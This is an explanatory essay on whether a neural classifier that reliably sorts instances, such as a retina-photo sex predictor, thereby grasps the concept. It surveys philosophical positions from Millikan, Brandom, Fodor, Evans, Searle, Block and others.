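# Whether a classifier that reliably sorts instances of a concept thereby grasps the concept

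## Sorting, having a procedure and grasping a concept

A classifier is a system that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. A spam filter is a classifier, and so is a program that marks a photograph of a mole as harmless or suspicious. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Their makers supply examples instead of writing a rule for telling the categories apart, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its answers fit the examples. The resulting network is often very accurate, but often nobody, including its makers, can say how it tells one category from another. A concept is what a thinker uses to think of things as being of one kind. To grasp a concept is to have and understand it, which seems to take more than responding correctly to its instances. How much more it takes, and whether reliable sorting could be enough, are disputed.

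In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) described a network that predicts a patient's sex with few errors from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Eye doctors cannot do this. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than guessing and no better than 31 people without their expertise. The network's makers therefore had no list of telltale marks to build into it, and its success did not by itself give them one.

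### How training produces a classifier

Poplin and colleagues started from photographs of 284,335 patients, with labels that recorded each patient's sex. The network is a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns the pixel values of a photograph into a score. The operations contain adjustable numbers, the weights, and this network had 22 million of them. At the start the weights are random and the scores worthless. For each photograph, the training program compares the network's score with the label, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in whichever direction makes that error smaller. If E is the error and w one of the weights, the shift in its simplest form is

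w → w − η · ∂E/∂w

where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w increases, and η is a small number that keeps each step short. The program repeats this for photograph after photograph until the scores fit the labels. Nobody tells it anything about blood vessels or the optic nerve. The photographs, the labels and the size of the error are all that the training has to go on.

A network with so many weights can fit the accidents of its training photographs, much as a pupil can memorise the answers to last year's examination, so its makers keep some photographs out of training. Poplin and colleagues used one small group of these to decide when to stop, ending the training once the score on that group no longer improved. For the final test they used different patients, 12,026 from a British research collection and 999 from an American eye-screening service. In both groups the network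 scored 0.97 on a measure called the area under the curve. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, chosen at random, it rates the man's as more likely to be a man's about 97 times in 100, where guessing would give 50.

Such a score holds for cases that resemble the held-out ones. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained another network for the same task in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). It classified 86.5% of the held-out photographs correctly, but only 78.6% of those from an eye hospital where many patients had diseased retinas.

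### Why the weights yield no rule

The people who train a network can print every weight and follow every multiplication, but the way the operations fit together leaves them without an account of what the arithmetic as a whole does.

The operations are arranged in layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually replacing a negative total with zero. The first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer takes in the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer produces the scores for the categories. The numbers that the units pass on for a given photograph are the network's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary from photograph to photograph.

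A person can sometimes interpret the weights in a network's first layer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) uses small image classifiers whose first-layer units each cover a patch of three by three pixels in three colours, and so have 27 weights. If the weights on the left of the patch are positive and those on the right negative, the unit has a high activation wherever the picture is brighter on the left, and it can fairly be called an edge detector. In one of these networks, a unit in the next layer has 144 weights, which apply to the activations of sixteen first-layer units, so interpreting them requires knowing what those sixteen units respond to. Two layers further on, each unit combines 1,024 activations. Training selects the weights only for low error, so there is no reason to expect the intermediate units to correspond to anything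 that has a name. These networks have about 127,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the retina classifier.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. A competent programmer can understand those lines completely, but nobody understands the trained network nearly as well. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), the main thing then known about good weights was that optimisation can find them. More hopefully, the same review cites a study that could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%. This suggests that a much shorter description exists, although a shorter list of weights would not yet be a rule.

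Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model made by Anthropic, every weight of his small classifiers as plain text, with no way to run them, and asked what they sorted. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the model correctly found that the final weights separate the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to other positions in the output. The model again picked out the right group, but all its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong, because it had relied on the usual order of the CIFAR-10 labels. It also mistook a network that sorted satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal pictures. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so that the network no longer worked, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though its stated confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

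These are mostly single runs with one model, and Ahmed calls them exploratory. He also reports a contrary claim by Takehi and colleagues, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can name the game a small network plays from its weights alone. In that experiment the prompt explained what each input channel stood for, which Ahmed's prompts did not. A reader who already knows what the inputs mean may therefore be able to learn something from the weights, but that is still far from finding a rule for telling men's retinas from women's.

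### Three achievements

Someone who says the network "knows" what a man's retina looks like could mean any of three things. The first is that it sorts correctly, giving the right category to instances and non-instances by whatever means. The second is that it has a recoverable procedure, a statement of how the sorting works that someone else could follow or check. (A printout of 22 million weights is literally a procedure, but no person could check it against anything they know about eyes.) The third is that it grasps the concept.

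People sort without a procedure all the time. Most of us can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but hardly anyone could describe that face well enough for a stranger to do the same. Native speakers notice at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but often can't say which rule it breaks. Because this kind of recognition is so common, a network's inability to state a procedure does not by itself count against its grasp of a concept.

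Someone can also know a procedure for sorting and still be unable to sort. A beginner may have memorised what the field guide says about an edible mushroom and its poisonous lookalike, including their colour, their smell and the way the gills run down the stem, yet be unable to tell which one is in the basket. The procedure is sound, and a practised forager could follow it.

Grasping a concept is different from both sorting its instances and having a procedure for sorting them. Suppose a clerk is told to put every form whose number begins with 7 in the left-hand tray. The clerk can sort without error and state the full procedure without knowing that those forms are claims for widows' pensions. People can also grasp a concept without being able to sort its instances. Everyone who meets a pair of identical twins understands what it is for one of them to be the elder, but nobody can tell at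 sight which one it is. Similarly, the ophthalmologists know what it is for a patient to be female, but they could only guess from the photographs which patients were.

These people do seem able to sort by other means, since the twins have birth certificates and the doctors have medical records and genetic tests. The examples therefore show only that a person can grasp a concept without being able to sort a particular kind of input by it. They do not settle the harder question of whether anyone could grasp a concept with no way at all of telling what falls under it.

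### What understanding might consist in

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main positions on what it would take for a machine to understand something, but doesn't choose among them. The authors treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and want any claim about it to specify both. The retina classifier's target might be human sex, including all the biology involved, or only the visible difference between men's and women's retinas in images from a certain camera. The test score bears directly only on the visible difference.

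Their central illustration uses two invented systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed distances, so far after one second, so far after two. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian mechanics,

d = ½ g t²

where t is the time in seconds and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the observations in the table, so for times that the table covers LOOK-UP can be the more accurate of the two. On the test in the example LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. Two imaginary scientists accept these figures and disagree about what follows. Dr Benchmark takes performance on the test to be at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode regards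 the scores as indirect evidence and favours EQUATION, because its inner workings capture how distance depends on time.

Dr Benchmark holds a simple form of an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. Such accounts differ over which abilities count. Some philosophers emphasise solving problems, others emphasise answering questions about what would have happened had things been different, and some include recognising instances. If recognising instances counts, a classifier that sorts well already has some understanding of its target, and its critics have no further fact to ask about.

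An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP, however. If the table has entries only for whole seconds and someone asks about two and a half, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives nothing, so EQUATION has the wider ability despite its lower score. It is hard to say how wide that ability is, because any finite set of tests is compatible with more than one answer. Given its success with objects in a vacuum, EQUATION could be credited with understanding falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Unlike LOOK-UP, the retina classifier can handle new cases, since it gives mostly right answers for photographs that were not in its training data. This shows that it is more than a table of stored photographs, but not that it works in anything like the way EQUATION does.

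Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in what is inside the system, such as its representations (internal states that carry information about something and that the system uses for that reason) or the algorithm it runs. EQUATION contains an explicit representation of the dependence of distance on time, and LOOK-UP does not, regardless of how either scores. The difficulty for this account is saying which internal properties matter and how to establish that a system has them. These properties must also affect what the system does. Chen and colleagues imagine a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, although research reveals that the person's brain encodes information corresponding to the law. Few of us would say that this person understands the law.

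On an ability-based account, the opacity of networks is a nuisance for engineers but does not affect the question of grasp, because anyone can test what a network does without knowing how it does it. The answer on a model-based account, however, depends on how the network works, which opacity hides.

Chen and colleagues also describe two requirements that one can add to either account, the first of which concerns causal history. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, outputs "class 949" for certain pictures. The number is connected with strawberries only because the training pictures for that class showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. On this view, such facts help determine what the system understands. Suppose also that a therapy program has come to know a patient called Alex, and that conversations with a different Alex,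 whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that it understands only the first Alex is relying on history, because nothing else distinguishes them. History can even support the claim that LOOK-UP understands something, since its table may come straight from measurements of real falling objects, but that claim would be narrow.

The other requirement concerns experience. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. Understanding the word seems to involve something the girl has not yet felt, not just knowing the vocabulary. This requirement is somewhat plausible for love or grief, but rather less so for the sex of a retina. It is also hard to apply to machines, because there is no generally accepted way to measure experience.

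The two scientists disagree about whether performance constitutes understanding or is merely evidence of it, and rerunning the test cannot settle that. Researchers' habits suggest that it is evidence. They seldom credit a system with understanding only the questions in a benchmark; they infer a more general ability, or some internal property, that would explain the score. That inference needs support from outside the test. A high mark in the bar examination is good evidence of legal understanding in a human candidate, because in people the mark tends to go with knowledge and experience beyond the questions asked. A language model's mark has no such background to support it. Similarly, a child who picks out dogs without error has nearly always learned a good deal else about dogs, such as that they eat and have puppies. The retina network learned only from photographs and labels, so unless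 we adopt an account on which its score constitutes grasp, we need another kind of evidence to show that it grasps the concept.

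## Philosophical arguments on whether sorting is enough

Psychologists often test whether a child or an animal has a concept by checking whether it can tell instances of the concept from other things. In *Having Concepts* (2004), the philosopher Jerry Fodor quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's summary of this consensus. He finds the same idea in much of twentieth-century philosophy, where having a concept is a matter of what one can do, and sorting is a large part of it. Fodor thought this view badly wrong, but even the philosophers who come closest to defending it mostly require more than accurate sorting.

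### Concepts as abilities to recognise things

Ruth Millikan's *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) makes recognition central to having a concept. It focuses on concepts of what she calls substances: individuals such as Mama, stuffs such as milk, and natural kinds such as mice. A creature can learn something about a substance on one occasion and use it on another. For example, someone who sees one cat eat fish can expect the next cat to eat fish too. Red squares are not substances, since there is nothing to learn about them beyond what one can learn separately about red things and about squares.

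Remembering a thing's properties is useful because most of them are hidden most of the time. A man who knows Greek, for example, is seldom speaking it when his friends meet him. But a person who knows that yoghurt is good to eat and that there is yoghurt in the refrigerator won't realise there is something good to eat there unless she grasps that both facts concern the same stuff. She must be able to recognise yoghurt under new conditions to use what she knows about it and to learn more. Millikan holds that having a concept of yoghurt consists largely in this ability to re-identify it.

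The ability to recognise something is fallible, and no single method of recognition defines the thing recognised. People know their relatives by face, voice, footsteps and handwriting, any of which can mislead them. A child who calls lions and tigers "kitty" may already have the concept of a cat but apply it badly, much as someone who keeps falling off a bicycle is still learning to ride it. This is why Millikan insists that an ability is not a disposition. If the child's concept covered everything the child was disposed to call "kitty", it would include lions, and the child could never misapply it.

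One question is what makes the child wrong. *Identifying, reidentifying, and misidentifying* (1999), a commentary on an earlier article by Millikan, objects that a mistake requires a norm, and that her account may have no room for one because she denies that a description fixes what a concept is of. One answer is that a state's function supplies the norm, so a state whose function is to represent cats is in error when a lion triggers it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training can give a network's internal states such functions, because training is a form of selection. If that is right, the retina classifier makes a real mistake when it labels a photograph of a woman's retina as a man's, and the capacity for error does not distinguish trained networks from thinkers.

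Millikan also requires a second ability, on which a bare classifier does worse. To have a concept of a substance, one must understand something of what recognising it is useful for, including which questions about it make sense. One can ask how tall Mama is or at what temperature gold melts, but not how tall gold is or at what temperature chairs melt. A system that only outputs "cat" cannot pose questions about cats or store the answers. Gathering information matters even more in Millikan's *Unicepts* (2025), which largely replaces concepts with "unicepts". Each unicept belongs to one person, links everything that person remembers about some subject, and is about whatever it has been collecting information on. On this view, Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could think and write about clouds and the colour red because she had gathered information about them through language, even though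 she could not sort anything by colour.

Millikan's account of substances probably does not cover a category such as "male". Papineau (2002) explains that Millikan distinguishes concepts that identify substances from concepts that classify things by their properties. Properties exclude one another, so recognising them takes a richer cognitive structure that includes negation. Someone who classifies a patient as male has to grasp that this rules out female. The retina network never assigns both labels to a photograph, but this is because its makers set up the output as a single score that runs from one category to the other.

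### Comprehension built from competences

Daniel Dennett gives a more general reason for taking bare skill seriously. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, starts from a Victorian critic's complaint that, on Darwin's theory, one need not know how to make a perfect machine in order to make it. Dennett accepts the idea and finds a parallel in the work of Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computing, in that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. In a talk transcribed by Big Think, a website that publishes talks and interviews, Dennett says that comprehension is an effect of many competences. Parents send their children to university in the belief that comprehension is the source of competence, which he says is backwards. Kerr (2017) quotes a passage from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps* (2013) in which bacteria and trees do remarkable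 things without understanding any of them, while human comprehension consists of structures with only a minimal "semi-comprehension".

If this is right, the fact that a classifier consists of multiplications does not rule out understanding, since human understanding also consists of parts that understand little or nothing. But the argument does not show that any particular part understands. Dennett's example of competence with no comprehension at all is the bacterium, and a classifier with one output is far more like a bacterium than a person. Sorting could be one of the competences that add up to grasp, but the argument does not establish which others are needed or how they have to fit together.

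### Recognising cases without a definition

Philosophers themselves are better at sorting instances of a concept than at defining it. The standard definition of knowledge was justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is justified and true, yet most philosophers who read the story agree that it is not knowledge. Many have since tried to repair the definition, but no repair has won general agreement.

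Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025), in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, imagine an epistemologist who publishes a definition of knowledge and, months later, reads a counterexample that she immediately sees is genuine. Her recognition is puzzling if she lacked the criteria for knowledge, but if she had them, it is unclear why she published a faulty definition. Baumgaertner and Molyneux argue that it only names the puzzle to say she has recognitional but not criterial knowledge, like the American judge Potter Stewart, who could not define pornography but said he knew it when he saw it. That answer also allows for only two levels of difficulty, whereas there seem to be three: devising a sound definition is very hard, devising a counterexample to someone else's is moderately hard, and checking a counterexample is almost effortless. They explain the differences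 by the amount of work each task takes. Finding a counterexample takes many rounds of judging cases, and finding a definition takes many rounds of looking for counterexamples.

This explanation is more favorable to classifiers than one might expect. If a doctor proposed a rule for telling men's retinas from women's, a simple search program could run through photographs until the rule and the classifier disagreed. If the classifier was right about that photograph, the two programs together would have found a counterexample to the rule. On Baumgaertner and Molyneux's account, a philosopher who refutes a definition of knowledge does work with much the same structure.

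Philosophers' failure to define knowledge is good evidence that people can grasp a concept without being able to define it. But it isn't evidence that judging cases correctly is enough for grasp, because the people who judge these cases also know other things about knowledge. They know, for example, that nobody can know something false, and that a person who knows the way to the station is worth asking.

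### Labelling and describing

According to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and his successor Robert Brandom, a system that can only sort lacks any grasp of what its verdicts imply. A thermometer responds reliably to temperature without having the concept of temperature. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, points out that even a lump of iron responds differently to different surroundings, rusting in some and not in others. If responding differently were enough for applying concepts, nearly everything would apply them.

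He then imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever something red is in view. The parrot may be as accurate as any human observer. But a speaker who calls a thing red knows that it must therefore be coloured, and that the claim is false if the thing is wholly green. The parrot draws no conclusions from its squawk and recognises nothing as evidence against it.

Brandom puts a person in the same position to show that the trouble isn't just the parrot's small brain. She receives a wand with a light on its handle and learns that the light goes on if and only if the wand is pointing at something "grivey". She finds that loudspeakers and cats are grivey, while microphones and dogs are not. She can now sort everything into grivey and non-grivey things, perhaps infallibly, but she is only labelling them, because she has no idea what she has found out about the cat. Now suppose she is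 clearing an attic where the owner has put coloured stickers on the boxes. At first she knows only that boxes with the same colour have something in common. Once she learns that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means look again, the stickers describe the boxes. In Sellars's phrase, words describe things only because they place them "in a space of implications".

Brandom thinks it doesn't matter whether the sorter was born with the skill or learned it, or whether it can combine simple distinctions into complicated ones. A system that learns to pick out things that are red and either round or striped has still mastered only a compound label. The retina network learned its skill, but in this respect it is like the parrot. Brandom doesn't object to others calling mere labels "concepts", provided that they don't then treat those labels as descriptions.

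Brandom also uses Michael Dummett's idea that an expression has both circumstances in which it is right to apply it and consequences of applying it. Two expressions can share the same circumstances but have different consequences. "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" are appropriate to assert on roughly the same occasions, but only the first implies that there will be a book. Someone who learned only when to say each sentence would miss this difference.

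The view is vulnerable where the consequences are practical. Brandom accepts that a classification can describe by virtue of what it leads someone to do, as with the boxes. An engineer could connect a colour sensor to a conveyor belt that tips red-stickered boxes into a skip. Something now follows from the sensor's label, but few people would say that the machine describes the boxes as rubbish. Brandom's broader account of assertion suggests a reply. To make a claim is to commit oneself, and to understand a claim is to know what would entitle someone to it and what is incompatible with it. Nothing in the conveyor treats a family photograph album in the box as a reason against tipping it. That seems the right reply, but it makes grasp depend on sensitivity to reasons, which is much more than having an effect further down the line. (Whether a speaker can borrow the missing knowledge from experts,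 as Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued, is a separate matter.)

### Recombining concepts

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher of language, proposed a related test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which he called the Generality Constraint. According to *The generality of particular thought*, the constraint says that someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a has other properties and that other things are F, within some reasonable range of properties and things. For example, anyone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is tired can also think that Anna is tired. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) treats the constraint as a necessary condition for conceptual thought but notes considerable debate about its wording. Evans's own formulation is disputed, and *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker version over the strong one.

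The retina classifier can label one photograph after another as male, which looks a little like thinking that each patient is male. But a version with only this output cannot think that the same patient is old or that he smokes. Its makers could add outputs for age and smoking, so that it attached several labels to each photograph, but it still could not combine them in ways nobody had built in, such as thinking that this patient is male and his sister is not. The idea behind the constraint is that a thinker uses the same concept in all these thoughts, including new ones.

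Brandom draws a similar lesson from the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who says "If this patient is male, the hospital has mixed up its records" uses the concept "male" without claiming that the patient is male. A system that can only issue verdicts cannot suppose something without asserting it.

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) sets out to say, concept by concept, what a thinker must do to possess each one. His simplest case is conjunction, the concept that English speakers express by "and". As Fodor reports it, conjunction is the concept C such that, to possess it, a thinker must find these steps compelling, without needing any further argument for them, and must do so because of their form:

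from p, together with q, infer p C q

from p C q, infer p

from p C q, infer q

An electronic AND gate has two inputs and one output, and the output is on exactly when both inputs are. It perfectly sorts pairs in which both members are on from all other pairs. One could see its operation as something like inferring "p and q" from p and q, but it does nothing like inferring p or q from "p and q", because it cannot start from the conjunction, and it does not find any inference compelling.

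A classifier does somewhat better with concepts that apply directly to what one can observe. According to Fodor, accounts of this kind treat the ability to sort as one condition for having such a concept, and the others can include making certain inferences. A colour classifier might therefore meet one condition for having the concept red, because it can tell red things from the rest, but fail another, because it never infers that a red thing is coloured. These accounts also make it plausible that a colour-blind person lacks the concept red. Millikan's treatment of Helen Keller suggests otherwise. Keller was blind, but she could use the word "red" in conversation much as other people do. It is not obvious which view is right.

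### Triangles and pet fish

Fodor rejects both sorting and inference as accounts of having a concept. His first example against sorting is someone who has the concept of a barking thing but not of a dog. If dogs and only dogs bark, this person can sort dogs without error. An obvious remedy is to ask how the person would sort other possible cases, such as a fox that barked or a dog that didn't. Fodor's next example is meant to show that this remedy doesn't always work.

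Every possible triangle is a trilateral, a closed figure with three straight sides, and every possible closed trilateral is a triangle. So anyone who sorts triangles perfectly also sorts trilaterals perfectly, in every possible case. Yet the concepts are different, because one is about angles and the other about sides, and a person might have the first without the second. Perfect sorting therefore does not settle which of the two concepts the sorter has. Requiring the sorter to sort the figures *as triangles* would make the explanation circular, because sorting them that way already requires having the concept of a triangle.

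This argument is hard to resist if one looks only at the sorter's verdicts. Even perfect testing would not answer it, so the problem differs from the everyday one that a finite test leaves several rules open. But the argument still allows us to look at how the sorter works. One machine might measure angles and another count sides, and this difference would bear on which concept, if either, to credit each with. Fodor thinks that having a criterion in mind involves a representation of it that plays the right kind of causal role in the sorting. That would be a fact about the system's internal workings, which are what matter on a model-based account of understanding.

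He makes a similar point about pain. If an observer sorts people in pain from people not in pain by their behaviour, this may show only that the observer has the concept of a certain kind of behaviour. The retina network sorts men from women by how their retinas look, so its success might show at most that it has the concept of a certain look that happens to go with being male.

Fodor's other argument is about how concepts combine. Nobody can sort every dog from everything else, since some dogs are too far away, some died long ago, and some may look too much like cats. Having the concept of a dog therefore cannot require perfect sorting. At most, it could require the ability to recognise good instances in favourable conditions. But people who have the concepts of a pet and a fish can ordinarily also think about pet fish, and the standard explanation is that they build the complex concept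 out of the simple ones. Recognitional abilities do not combine in this way. A goldfish is a good example of a pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, and a goldfish bowl is an unusual place to find either. Favourable conditions can also conflict, as with Fodor's invented night-flying bluebird, because blue is easiest to see by day and a night-flier is easiest to spot at night. Someone could therefore be good at recognising pets and good at recognising fish but poor at recognising pet fish. If having a concept included being able to recognise its good instances, that person would have the two simple concepts but lack the complex one, which contradicts the standard explanation.

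A defender of sorting can reply that the recognitional requirement applies only to simple concepts, and that people form complex concepts by combining simple ones. This seems reasonable, but it gives up the claim that having a concept is in general an ability to sort. Fodor's argument also depends on sorters being fallible. If one device detected pets perfectly in all conditions and another did the same for fish, an AND gate connected to both would detect pet fish perfectly. But real classifiers are fallible. The network that Korot and colleagues trained did worse at the eye hospital, so its skill depended on favourable conditions in the way Fodor describes.

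### Why Fodor rejects inference as well

Fodor thinks Brandom's inferential view is no better than the recognitional one. He asks which inferences a person has to accept to have the concept of a tree. If the answer is all of them, no two people share the concept, since everyone has some eccentric beliefs about trees. If the answer is only some, there must be a principled way to separate the inferences that belong to the concept from those that just reflect widely known facts about trees. That would require a distinction between truths of meaning and other truths, which Fodor, following W. V. Quine, believes nobody has managed to draw. He also argues that inferential roles, like recognitional skills, fail to combine as concepts do. Fodor and Lepore (2001) apply this objection directly to Brandom's version in *Brandom's Burdens*.

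Fodor also finds a circle in explaining the concept of conjunction by the inferences a person accepts. A person might accept "John swims and Mary swims" exactly when she accepts both halves, but do so by reflex or because of a strange disease. She has the concept only if she accepts the sentence because both halves are true, and having that reason seems to require the concept already. So Peacocke adds that she must accept the inferences because of their form. Fodor replies that if "form" means logical form, recognising it requires recognising a conjunction, and if it means only the arrangement of the words, it has nothing to do with whether the inference is valid. He says that, in general, a person must understand a premise before she can infer anything from it.

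Fodor replaces both views with the claim that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such. Thinking about Granny's favourite animals is not enough, even if they are dogs, unless one thinks of them as dogs. McGinn's *Fodor on Concept Possession* quotes a later work in which Fodor extends this account to the concepts of tables and prime numbers, and to all others that one can predicate of things.

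Fodor's alternative is hard to dispute but also hard to apply, because it gives no test for whether a network or a parrot can think about red things as such. Fodor says he has not proved it and has only tried to show that its rivals fail. Brandom also counts Fodor's theory of what mental states represent among those that develop the old idea of reliable response. This is somewhat awkward for Fodor, since a classifier's internal state may well respond reliably to triangles. His arguments show that having a concept does not consist in sorting, but they don't show that a system that sorts well lacks the concept.

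### Being right without reasons

Perhaps asking whether the network has the concept is too demanding, and we should ask only whether it *knows* that a given retina is a man's, since it is nearly always right. Philosophers have long disputed whether reliability without reasons can give knowledge, and much of the dispute centres on two invented examples. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or for his having it. He comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. In Keith Lehrer's example, a surgeon has secretly implanted a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He accepts that it is 104 degrees but has no idea why he thinks so. BonJour and Lehrer conclude that neither man knows, because from his own point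 of view his belief is no better than a hunch.

Reliabilists hold that a true belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot justify it. They point out that small children and animals seem to know many things they cannot defend. Alvin Goldman, the best-known reliabilist, answered the case of Norman by saying that Norman should distrust his belief, because if he had such a power he would presumably have come across some sign of it, and he hasn't. Others accept that Truetemp knows the temperature and attribute the contrary impression to the oddness of the story. Goldman's criticism of Norman does not apply to a network that is incapable of considering evidence about its own reliability, because the network cannot be at fault for ignoring that evidence.

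Brandom takes a position between the two sides and explains it using the chicken sexer. In philosophers' simplified version of the trade, the sexer tells male chicks from female ones without knowing how. Brandom agrees with reliabilists that the sexer can know a chick is male. An onlooker who knows the sexer's record can vouch for him and rely on what he says. But Brandom denies that all knowledge could be like this. In a discussion of Sellars, Brandom (2026) explains that to call a state knowledge, or even belief, is to place it among things that can be reasons for one another. The sexer's verdict belongs among them because he knows what a male chick is and what follows from a chick being male. In a community where everybody responded reliably but nobody gave or asked for reasons, there would be no beliefs for that reliability to support.

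This seems to me the decisive point for classifiers, whichever side is right about Norman.

Norman already has the concept of a president, and Truetemp the concept of temperature. Nobody doubts that they have beliefs, and the dispute is over whether those beliefs amount to knowledge. So even if reliabilism is entirely correct, the network could know that a patient is male only if it could already believe it, and for that it would need the concept.

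### Rooms and tables

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is a thought experiment directed against the idea that behaviour of any kind, however rich, could be enough for understanding. A man who speaks only English sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and he follows the rules for matching shapes with shapes and passes other slips out. The people outside think the answers come from a native speaker, but the man understands no Chinese. He does everything that a computer following the same rules would do, so Searle concludes that following a program is never sufficient for understanding.

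The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders say that the man's head would then contain a second system, whose understanding is not his. Another reply is to put the program into a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle objected that the cameras would only give the man more symbols.

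With enough time, a clerk could do the retina network's calculations by hand and report each patient's sex without knowing that the numbers came from photographs. He would clearly not be using the concept of sex. Defenders of the systems reply can accept this, but they dispute the inference that the network also fails to grasp the concept. Their reply blocks Searle's conclusion, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system does understand.

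The robot reply also draws attention to a connection with the world that a classifier has and many symbol-manipulating programs lack. The retina network's output does at least depend on the eyes of actual patients. *Truly Part Of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, recalls Drew McDermott's complaint about early AI programs that recorded facts such as "happiness is a state of mind". If one replaces the English words with arbitrary codes, nobody can work out from the program what it was about. Links between symbols, on their own, can leave the symbols without meaning. This is a reason to think that inference without any recognition might be no better than recognition without inference, although Keller's case suggests that the recognition need not be of any particular kind.

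Ned Block (1981) imagines a machine cruder than Searle's room. Its makers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say in a conversation of a given length, and the machine looks up each reply in this table. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it obviously has no intelligence of its own. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, works the same way on a smaller scale. One can imagine a similar table for retinas, with an entry of "male" or "female" for every possible photograph.

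Critics reply that no such machine could exist. Even if only ten words could follow each word in a hundred-word conversation, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block's claim is about what intelligence is, so the impossibility of building the machine does not refute it. But it does mean that anything of realistic size that converses well must use a more compact method than looking up complete answers.

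Beckmann and Queloz apply this to large language models, which sceptics have portrayed as approximations to Block's machine. They argue that a single model can contain both memorised fragments and more unified mechanisms, so one has to ask which of them the model uses for each task. Thought experiments cannot answer that question because it is about particular systems.

The table below concerns a system that labels every possible input correctly and can do nothing else. Most of the philosophers listed did not discuss exactly such a system, so the last column gives what their positions imply about it.

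| Position | What it requires | A perfect sorter with no other ability |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting as sufficient | Telling instances from non-instances | Has the concept |
| Millikan | Re-identifying a thing, and grasping what can be learned about it | Has at most the first ability |
| Dennett | Many competences that together make up comprehension | Is competent without comprehending |
| Sellars and Brandom | Knowing what follows from a classification and what counts against it | Labels things but does not describe them |
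| Evans | Being able to recombine the concept freely with others | Lacks the concept |
| Peacocke | Meeting the conditions specific to each concept, often inferential ones | Meets at most the sorting condition on an observational concept |
| Fodor | Being able to think about the things as such | May or may not have the concept; its sorting does not settle which |
| BonJour and Lehrer | For knowledge, some reason available to the believer | Does not know that its verdicts are true |
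| Reliabilists | For knowledge, a true belief from a reliable process | Knows, if it has beliefs at all |
| Searle | More than following a program | Does not understand by virtue of its program |
| Block | The right kind of internal processing | Has no intelligence if it works from a table; otherwise the answer depends on how it works |

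## Experiments on people and animals that learn to sort without a rule

People often do things well without being able to say how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, built a theory of knowledge on this fact. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote, and his first examples were cycling and swimming. A cyclist must be making the right adjustments to stay upright, but she may ride just as well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of what they are.

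He found the same thing in recognition. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could put together a suspect's face, but the likeness was only one clue among others. A real photograph can fail too. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking about.

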